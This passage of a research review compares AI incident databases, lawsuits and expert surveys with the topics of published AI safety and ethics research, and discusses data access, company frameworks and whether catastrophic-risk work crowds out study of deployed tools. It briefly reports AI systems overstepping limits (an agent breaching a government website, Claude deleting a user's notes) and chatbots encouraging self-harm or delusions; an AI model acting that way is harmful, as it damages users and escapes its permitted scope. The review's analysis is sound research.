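Medical device makers must report serious failures, but none of these arrangements imposes a similar duty. A legal publisher whose product states the opposite of what a court decided doesn't have to tell its other customers, even if a judge has fined the lawyer who relied on it.

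Law has the most published cases of AI error of the three fields, partly because it has the most checking. In a contested case, the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation. A refused borrower has no opposing side to check the lender's decision and sees only their own letter, so even a large bias might go unnoticed without data on thousands of other applicants. American mortgage lenders must publish data on applications, including race, which lets outsiders look for unequal results, but the data don't record whether a language model was involved.

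Public agencies could produce better evidence than either field without waiting for 2027. They keep the files and have no competitors, and Michigan has already shown that an agency can review thousands of past decisions. Michigan did so only after people had lost wages and tax refunds. An agency that rechecked a few hundred randomly chosen decisions each year could find the same fault much sooner.

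## Whether research follows recorded harm

Rechecking a random sample of an agency's decisions can give its error rate. Judging whether researchers neglect a risk relative to its harm would require comparable figures for scams, biased loans, wrong medical notes and other harms from AI, and nobody has them. Researchers instead use lawsuits, companies' own disclosures, expert opinion and databases built mostly from news stories.

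### How a case becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020 and covers events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for an event to be included, and combine all reports of one event into a single entry. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It considers the records fairly reliable, but notes that the editors work slowly and that coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases.

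The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the same job. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model merges events that look alike. The system collects articles on an event for only four days, so a story that resurfaces later may get a second entry.

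The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks rather than incidents. It combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 narrower types (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). A related project applies these categories to 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model sorts the entries. In an early version, the model classified each case in one request and rated its severity in another (Mylius, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). Spot checks suggested that about a fifth of the severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points.

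These sources overlap, and their totals depend on what each one includes. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the two databases with a third, removed duplicates and screened the OECD's entries for actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Two months later, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* alone listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

### Incidents beside papers

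The AI Incident Database publishes counts by MIT category for 988 of its entries. Stanford HAI used keywords to identify 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2025. Some papers had more than one topic, so the last column gives each topic's share of the 1,756 topic labels.

| Kind of incident | Entries | Share | Nearest research topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (283) and system failures (261) | 544 | 55% | Security and safety | 641 | 37% |
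| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% | Fairness and bias | 462 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% | No separate topic | – | – |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | Privacy and data governance | 248 | 14% |
| All others | 40 | 4% | No separate topic | – | – |
| No matching category | – | – | Transparency and explainability | 405 | 23% |

Dividing a topic's share of research by its share of incidents gives a crude index, where 1 means that the two match:

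index = share of research / share of incidents

The index is 0.7 for security and safety, 1.2 for fairness and 1.8 for privacy. If these figures are taken at face value, privacy gets the most research relative to its recorded harm, and security and safety get the least.

These indices change greatly with small choices about what to count. Transparency is a way of dealing with many harms rather than a harm itself, and leaving it out raises the safety index to 0.9 and the privacy index to 2.4. Only 115 of the 219 entries on discrimination and toxicity are about unfair discrimination. Comparing fairness research with those alone raises its index from 1.2 to 2.3, although some of the other 104 entries concern tools that work worse for certain groups and arguably belong in the comparison too.

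The dates don't match either, since the entries go back many years and the papers are all from 2025. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all entries to misuse, but 57% of entries from 2025.

The comparison is more useful within the first row. In that edition of the tracker, 329 of the 426 misuse entries were about fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports very few cyberattacks. Conference papers on safety mostly cover interpretability, alignment training and attacks on models, which have little to do with crimes such as cloning an actor's face to get money from his fans. Rao and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared recorded incidents with model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and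 manipulation.

AI safety research therefore plausibly neglects fraud relative to its recorded harm. The case that others neglect it too is weaker, because banks, police forces and social media companies all work on scams. Some of the best remedies, such as a delay on large payments to a new account, may not involve AI research.

The databases contain many cases of AI-assisted fraud, but the total harm it causes is unknown. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals' use of AI was well documented but that there was limited systematic data on how common and severe the harm is. According to Computer Weekly, the report says the risk of malicious use "remains difficult to assess" for this reason.

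### More news or more harm

A rise in entries can have several causes, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their argument amounts to this:

recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. If people used AI twice as much and journalists were equally likely to report a harm, harm per use fell by 22%. If journalists also became 50% more likely to report a harm, harm per use fell by nearly half. It is impossible to tell from the entries alone whether either of these happened or AI became more dangerous.

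News coverage can raise or lower the count of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI produces more reports, while familiar failures stop being news and go unreported. It suggests that this underreporting is probably the much larger effect. The OECD's monitor shows that incidents have grown in number but fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage while others lose it. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rarer or because editors are tired of it.

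A survey of business leaders suggests that many AI incidents go unrecorded. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of the organisations surveyed had an AI incident in 2025, and half of those reported between three and five. If just 10,000 organisations worldwide had incidents at the same rate, 800 would have had at least one, more than twice the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database for that year.

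### One victim or a million

Each entry covers one news story, so entries vary enormously in scale. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor added entries for Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which he got back, for 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, and for a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Each is a single entry, though the monitor classes the forecast as a hazard and the other two as incidents.

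Mengesha and colleagues tried to count people instead. They asked in how many conversations with American users a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of these described individuals, three reported safety tests, and three covered many people, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The rise from two cases to at least 10,000 is probably due more to entries that cover many people than to any change in chatbots.

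Mengesha and colleagues' method at least makes the uncertainty visible. The analyst has to define who is at risk, from what and over what period, and then estimate use and harm separately. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

Severity ratings don't fully account for differences in the size of incidents. In January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to one estimate quoted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). At that rate it would have made about 160,000 in a day. If a database treats the episode as one event, a count by category would give it the same weight as a single fake photograph.

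### Harms that never become events

Journalists need a specific event to report. A loan applicant who never learns that a model misjudged her can't tell a journalist about it, nor can a patient who doesn't know that an AI scribe left out a symptom. If doctors missed serious errors in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, a reporter could have found them only by reading the charts.

Gradual harm is also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that databases are more likely to capture sudden, legally visible events than slowly growing dependency or subtle persuasion. Every case in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

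Some broad social harms are missing from incident records because of how people classify incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year of the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor, which accepts job cuts as incidents, added several labour stories in two days. A reader relying on the MIT count could conclude that AI does almost no economic harm.

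Catastrophic risk is the extreme case, because recorded harm is useless for judging how much research it should get. Of the 261 system failures in the table, 253 are ordinary lapses in ability or reliability. The other eight, which cover AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities and two other types, make up 0.8% of all entries. The four catastrophic topics make up 1.3% of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, so by this comparison catastrophic risk already gets about its fair share of research. But the same reasoning would have justified spending nothing on reactor safety before the first reactor accident.

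A short record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is small. If the yearly risk is p and stays constant, the chance of ten years without one is

(1 − p)^10

If the yearly risk were 26%, there would still be a 5% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so a ten-year record like that would rule out only yearly risks above about 26% at the usual 5% threshold. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% risk by 2070 works out at roughly 0.1% a year. Ten years of data couldn't distinguish that from zero, and past years with weaker models are weak evidence about future ones. Near misses may help more. For example, the OECD lists an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026, but how such a breach relates to losing control of a far more capable system is still open to argument.

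### What lawsuits add

A lawsuit names a victim, describes a harm and gives the company a chance to answer. It can also force the company to hand over internal records, which a news report can't do. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that an alleged harm may not have occurred, even if it has a legal theory behind it. The number of suits also depends on whether victims know AI was involved, can afford a lawyer and live somewhere that allows the claim.

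Suits by governments avoid some of these limits. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has strong protections for young users. An attorney general can act for many residents who would never sue on their own, but chooses cases partly for their public appeal. Nine states suing within five months is therefore better evidence of concern about these harms than of how often they occur.

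The lawsuits are consistent with the databases. Booth reports that incidents arising from people's interaction with AI, including chatbot-induced delusions, rose in 2025 while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell. Yet Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no conference papers that year on AI's effects on thinking and mental health. Some of the missing research is probably in psychology and psychiatry journals. The lawsuits and databases also aren't independent, because news coverage of a lawsuit becomes a database entry. Even so, this looks like one of the better-supported gaps in research at AI conferences.

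Companies' own disclosures are a poor substitute for either source. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, so Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings of the companies involved. In half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next regular filing. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. Alphabet, for example, had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind that occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

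### Asking experts instead

Experts can consider harms that haven't happened, which no database can record. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 specialists for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Expert Survey*, which reports the results, covers 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Each specialist rated some of these areas for importance and tractability.

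The most promising work concerned early warning and monitoring of AI risks. The conference version, *Expert Survey*, singles out tests for dangerous capabilities (including weapons, hacking and deception), the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents. The incident databases would suggest quite different priorities, since most of what they record is fraud and unreliable products.

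The survey can't settle which source is right. Its stated purpose was to guide research that prevents severe harms as AI approaches human-level performance, and people who accept that purpose will tend to favour frontier risks. The list was also limited to technical research, so the survey couldn't show how experts would rank a dangerous-capability test against a field study of whether doctors read their notes. With 105 areas, few people rated each one. If every expert had rated 20, each area would have had about ten ratings, and one or two enthusiasts could have moved it a long way up the list.

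Importance and tractability also don't measure how much work already exists. A topic can score highly on both and already have plenty of researchers, so a ranking based on these scores is a more direct guide to good research than to neglected research.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities* is a separate exercise on AI security from Irregular, a security company with a stake in the subject. It rates shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response as the most cost-effective priorities, and says the field lacks common tools of this kind. Both groups of experts therefore favour work that would produce better records, however they rank the risks.

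### Regulated work in the records

The closest figure to a count for regulated workflows is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's estimate that 26% of entries involve systems the EU's AI Act would treat as high-risk. That would be about 416 entries if the share holds across all 1,600. The high-risk category includes policing and other uses outside medicine, law and finance, but excludes lawyers' research tools and probably many AI scribes. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low for regulated work, and it is hard to tell which.

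Trends in recorded incidents are just as hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that failures of ability or reliability made up a shrinking share of incidents from 2021 to 2025. Professional tools may have improved, but the share would also have shrunk if they had failed as often as before while deepfake scams multiplied. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all entries.

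The number of recorded harms depends heavily on who keeps the records. Charlotin's list of court cases has more entries for invented legal material than MIT's tracker has for incidents of every kind. Lawyers and litigants surely don't cause more harm with AI than everyone else combined, but their errors appear in public files. Michigan's false fraud findings hurt thousands of people but could be recorded as a single entry.

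The records show that existing rules don't prevent all serious failures in regulated work. They can't show how the harm from those failures compares with the harm from fraud or from chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, so they don't establish that research on regulated tools is neglected relative to harm. Trials and rechecks of past decisions are better evidence for that because they include the total number of cases examined, which makes it possible to calculate a failure rate. Reporting laws could eventually supply such totals too, but Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the EU, California and New York had AI-specific reporting requirements in law. None of the three requires the reports to be public.

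## Why deployed systems get less public study

Confidential incident reports partly explain why the public knows little about how AI systems fail in use, but not why so few researchers study those systems. Some critics blame the companies, which have reasons to keep quiet about their products' failures. Others point out that outsiders can't get the data, or that a field study takes far longer than a laboratory test. Company safety policies focus on other dangers, and the people who research AI's harms belong to communities that seldom work together. These explanations can all be true, so the important question is how much of the shortage of research each one accounts for.

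### What a company risks by publishing

Strauss and colleagues emphasise commercial incentives, calling secrecy about usage data "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". A company that studies its chatbot's effect on teenagers and finds harm has produced evidence for plaintiffs and given customers a reason to leave. Even if the company keeps the study private, a court can order it to hand the study over, so a cautious lawyer might advise against doing the study at all.

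Most of the evidence offered concerns products rather than research. After lawsuits alleged that Character.AI's bots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots. OpenAI lifted restrictions on generating images of real people. These decisions suggest that the companies put growth ahead of caution, but they don't show that anyone stopped a study. More direct evidence came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become reluctant to release papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

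The incentive explanation works better in a narrower form, in which companies publish research on flaws they want to fix and avoid flaws that help make a product profitable, such as a chatbot being hard to stop using. The paper counts don't fit a broader version, because safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI research (about 16%) than of the universities' (12%). The companies also published nearly as much as the universities on accuracy, even though hallucinations had already led to legal trouble, probably because a more accurate model is easier to sell.

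Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that transparency can also lower the liability of a developer that has acted responsibly. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that fear for their reputation is often a key reason developers adopt safety measures where regulation is unsettled. But the same fear could lead a company to fix a fault without disclosing it.

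### What companies have published about their users

Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have published several large studies of their own users, some with unflattering results. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on emotional reliance on ChatGPT. They analysed millions of conversations automatically, surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 people. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show how they would have fared without the chatbot.

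In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. Publishing such a number carries legal risk, but litigation may also have encouraged OpenAI to disclose it. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company. The estimate didn't cover what happened to these users afterwards.

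"Who's in Charge?", published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic and two universities, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for distortion, which is a problem for any company that uses ratings to improve its models. The researchers had only the transcripts, so they measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

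Other company studies describe use without looking for harm. "How People Use ChatGPT", by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), found that most messages were unrelated to work, but it left out business accounts. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task and occupation. Since September 2025 it has included some business traffic, which Strauss and colleagues had criticised Anthropic's earlier tool, Clio, for leaving out. In a later edition, Claude also estimates whether it succeeded at each task, but it uses only the conversation, so it would miss a medical error that only the patient's doctor could recognise.

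These studies show that companies sometimes publish awkward findings about their products in use. But the companies chose the questions, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private. None of the studies evaluates an AI scribe, a legal research tool or a lender's assistant as a product.

### Who holds the logs

Several organisations each hold part of the record of an AI scribe's work. The model's developer may keep the prompts and outputs for a while, the scribe company has the recordings and drafts if it keeps them, and the hospital has the signed notes. A researcher who wants to know which errors doctors miss needs both the drafts and the signed notes, so they need permission from at least two organisations.

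Outsiders can test a model through its public interface, but they learn only how it answers their own questions. They can also use collections of real conversations. WildChat, one of the best known, has about a million from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Those people may differ from ordinary users, and few doctors would paste a patient's history into such a service. Universities can also partner with AI companies, but Strauss and colleagues note that the companies usually restrict access tightly and must approve what the researchers publish.

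Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to data about high-risk uses. A company would provide three data streams through a secure connection: privacy-protected event logs, records of each step the system took, and details of the model's version, training and known limitations. A researcher could then link a bad answer to the version that produced it, which Fox and colleagues couldn't do for the scribes they tested. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel access.

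The privacy protection has a cost. Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In a common version, if each patient appears only once, the average error in a count is

average error = 1 / ε

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the average error is 10. That hardly matters in a national count of 4,000 wrong drug names, but it would make a count of four at a single clinic useless. Researchers looking for rare or local failures would probably need the auditors' level of access.

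The proposal borrows from finance, where US rules already require public reporting of some derivatives trades. Strauss and colleagues also compare it to the suspicious activity reports that banks must file with the US Treasury about possible financial crimes. The law protects banks from civil liability for reports made in good faith and penalises banks that fail to report. This model would help protect companies but do little to inform researchers, because banks are forbidden to reveal even that a report exists. A close copy for AI would disclose failures only to regulators.

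Researchers also need protection, because a company can close the account of someone who tests its product in ways its terms forbid. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to suspend or sue people who do safety research in good faith. The EU's Digital Services Act already goes further for social media by giving vetted researchers a way to request internal data from the largest platforms.

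Audits could provide some of the same information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to clarify what an audit can and can't conclude. It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audits would cover a developer's internal use of its own models, but they might not cover a scribe company that rents a model from one of these developers.

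To study a deployed system, researchers need records of its use, even when the model is open, meaning anyone can download it. François and colleagues argue that open models and tools make independent scrutiny easier and reduce the risk from unexpected updates. But when a clinic runs an open model, the clinic holds the logs, so a researcher can inspect every part of the model and still not know what happened to the patients.

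### A day or several years

Even with full access, studying a deployed system can take longer than testing a model on a benchmark. Running a model through an existing benchmark can take a day, but a study of whether doctors catch an AI scribe's errors needs ethical approval, patients' consent, a willing hospital and physicians with time to grade notes. If a benchmark paper takes four months from start to finish and a hospital study takes two years, a doctoral student could complete twelve benchmark papers or two hospital studies in four years. The supplier might also replace the model before either hospital study was published.

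Researchers know that benchmarks have limits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the 163 papers in their collection that engaged seriously with both AI safety and AI ethics or combined the two fields' concerns. About three quarters discussed what evidence a safety claim needs, the most common theme. In one of them, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that benchmarks can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behaviour. If researchers understand this and still mostly run benchmarks, cost is a more likely explanation than ignorance.

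Testing on examples from real use is only a partial remedy. Strauss and colleagues argue that "in-the-wild" benchmarks still depend on failures that someone has already noticed and labelled. These benchmarks can show whether a new model repeats a known mistake but are unlikely to reveal new ones.

Medicine provides some evidence that the time and expense of studies limit research even when researchers have access to data. Hospitals have patient records, ethics committees and experience of running trials, yet very few of their studies of language models are randomised trials. Many of the researchers presumably worked in or with hospitals, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. But the speed of the Nairobi trial suggests that a well-organised network of clinics can run such trials faster than researchers might expect.

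### What company frameworks leave out

Ease of measurement also affects which dangers companies promise to watch for. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frontier safety frameworks that companies had published. The table counts the threats listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Threat | Frameworks that cover it | Details |
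|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 of 12 | All but Cohere's |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 of 12 | All but Naver's |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8 of 12 | All but Meta's, G42's, Cohere's and Nvidia's |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 of 12 | Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 of 12 | Cohere's and Nvidia's |

None of the twelve has a separate category for errors in medical notes or legal research, though the entries on discrimination could apply to a biased lending tool. Cohere's framework also covers insecure code, perhaps because the company sells mainly to businesses. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* differs most clearly from the usual approach because it starts with the product. A first review during design assigns the product to a broad risk category. A more detailed review identifies hazards specific to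 its intended use, scores them and recommends ways to reduce them. The company then estimates the remaining risk.

Most frameworks may be narrower in scope simply because the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses. Risk management normally begins by defining what a system is for and where it will operate, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains. When the uses can't all be listed, it is easier to define the danger by what the model can do. But *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) finds that company frameworks often don't define risk explicitly or explain how thresholds were chosen. This makes it hard to tell whether a company considered and rejected a missing risk or never thought about it.

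New laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses all twelve against 65 criteria. California requires large developers to publish how they assess capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do. Such levels are hard to define for risks that depend on user behavior, such as whether a tired doctor reads a note.

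*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares the safety and legal compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published from 2023 to 2026. It calls important risks that don't fit a company's own framework "orphan risks". According to Maynard, four filters determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: how measurable a risk is, how severe it is, how easy it is to audit, and how much addressing it would hurt the company's competitive position. Maynard first worked on a version of the paper with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then rewrote it himself.

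His main example is persuasion. In December 2023 OpenAI's first framework treated it as seriously as cyberattacks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework, because the revised version covered only specific severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, which have no published thresholds. In May 2026 much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document OpenAI wrote in response to Californian and EU law.

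Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely that year, but the law had changed. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it. The example is fairly strong evidence that law can change which risks a company reports, but weaker evidence that it can change what the company researches, because OpenAI describes its manipulation work as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

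Scribe errors seem to receive even less oversight, because California's law concerns catastrophe and the MHRA's device rules don't cover basic scribes either. Their total harm could still be large. Suppose scribes draft 100 million notes a year and 0.8% of the signed notes contain a serious error, about the rate implied by the rough estimate from Taylor and colleagues' pilot. If one in a hundred of those errors gravely injured someone, 8,000 people would be hurt each year. That is similar in scale to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but testing what a model could help an attacker do wouldn't detect it.

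### How separate the two communities are

Two studies have measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. From 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linked those who had written together, and labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp.

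Links within the same camp make up 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links. For every link between the camps, there are therefore about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. That makes 4.91 same-camp links out of 5.91, or 83.1%, so Roytburg and Miller's calculation appears to use only two groups. Yet they classified 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) as having worked across both fields. They must have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each one to a camp.

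In the network, 83.1% of links stayed within a camp, compared with about half if the same authors had formed links at random. Some of that difference comes from the method. Two people who write a safety paper together both get credit for it, which makes them more likely to receive the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this built-in similarity. The real network would therefore look more divided than the shuffled ones even if authors had no preference for their own camp.

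According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results give a figure for authors instead. The 5% with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4%, so this dependence on a few people is mostly a feature of the whole network. By one measure, ethics researchers are also slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which complicates the idea of two closed camps. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 15.0% of ethics pairs and 23.6% of safety pairs.

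Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the content of papers instead of their authorship. They used the language model GPT-6 Luna to rate 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on two scales, leaving out 19 whose full text they couldn't get. One scale measured how seriously a paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the other how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed a paper as disengaged if it scored below 3 on both scales, as 95.4% of the papers did.

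Forty percent of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mentioned the other field, mostly in passing, so 95.4% is not the share that never did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but their scores can't show whether an author intended this. Someone who writes about making image recognition resistant to noise has little reason to discuss workplace surveillance. It is also hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without a similar figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

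The researchers checked 272 of the ratings, including all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model was initially modest, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures aren't fully independent of the model. They checked only 100 of the roughly 3,360 disengaged papers, but even if 2% of that group belonged elsewhere, disengagement would still be above 93%.

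Neither study shows that the divide reduces research on deployed systems. Papers in both fields rarely use evidence from such systems, so closer cooperation between the fields wouldn't automatically produce more of that evidence. The more important divide may be between both fields and the people who see failures in their jobs. François and colleagues describe barriers between researchers in responsible AI and "trust and safety" staff, who deal with abuse on online platforms.

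### Which explanations hold up

University researchers usually have no product to protect, yet only 6% of the universities' papers in Strauss and colleagues' count covered high-risk uses, compared with 4% of the companies'. Direct commercial incentives may explain the gap between the two figures, but they can't explain why the universities' figure is so low. Commercial incentives could still affect university research indirectly if companies withhold the data that researchers need.

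The cost of field studies explains more of the pattern. It affects companies and universities, safety and ethics researchers, and even doctors with access to their own hospital's records. It also helps explain why medical imaging has so many more prospective trials than AI scribes. A pathologist can often confirm whether a suspicious growth was cancer, but it is much harder to find out how a sentence missing from a scribe's note affected a patient. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies asked researchers why they chose one project over another.

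Strauss and colleagues also blame the philosophy of existential risk, which they say led researchers to look for danger inside the model. Many specialist funders do prefer work on catastrophic risk. But medical researchers also rely heavily on exam questions and simulated cases, and probably few chose those methods because they worry about human extinction. The philosophy may have influenced the AI companies but had little effect elsewhere.

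The evidence is therefore strongest for cost as a general cause. Lack of access clearly prevents some studies, such as an independent estimate of how many ChatGPT users become dependent on it, but nobody knows how many researchers would use the data if they had it. Commercial incentives have probably affected particular decisions, and an overall effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The frameworks' narrow scope is well documented, but its effect on research is also only plausible. The evidence is weakest for the safety–ethics divide as a cause of the shortage.

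If cost matters this much, opening companies' logs would help most with questions that researchers can answer from the logs alone. They could count how often a chatbot encouraged a delusion or a legal tool cited a case that didn't exist. To find out whether patients were worse off, they would still need hospitals' cooperation, patients' consent and funding.

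## Whether work on catastrophic risk competes with work on deployed tools or helps it

If a hospital can't find money for a field study of an AI tool, the money may have gone to research on AI catastrophe, or it may never have been available to hospitals. Whether the two kinds of work compete needs a separate answer for public attention, political attention, budgets and researchers' time, because people can worry about both dangers at once, but donors can't spend the same money on both.

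### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

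The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. So a small distraction effect is possible, but these experiments give little reason to believe in a large one.

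The experiments can't show what happens to budgets. Someone filling in a rating scale can be more worried about everything, whereas a minister or a foundation has to choose what to fund. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of news coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the data support little more than that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but not against effects on institutions' agendas, funding or regulators.

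Extinction may not have had much public attention to begin with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have failed to mobilise people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

### Politicians, employers and donors

*Big bang, low bar* recalls that in 2023 politicians in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament discussed existential risk from AI, and that the editors of *Nature* objected. Governments' next actions are harder to reconcile with the distraction argument.

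Britain provides the best case that the two compete. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023, initially had AI's effects on society among its priorities, along with dangerous capabilities and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed in its remit, but the government also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The institute has since funded the small projects on AI in clinics and courts described earlier.

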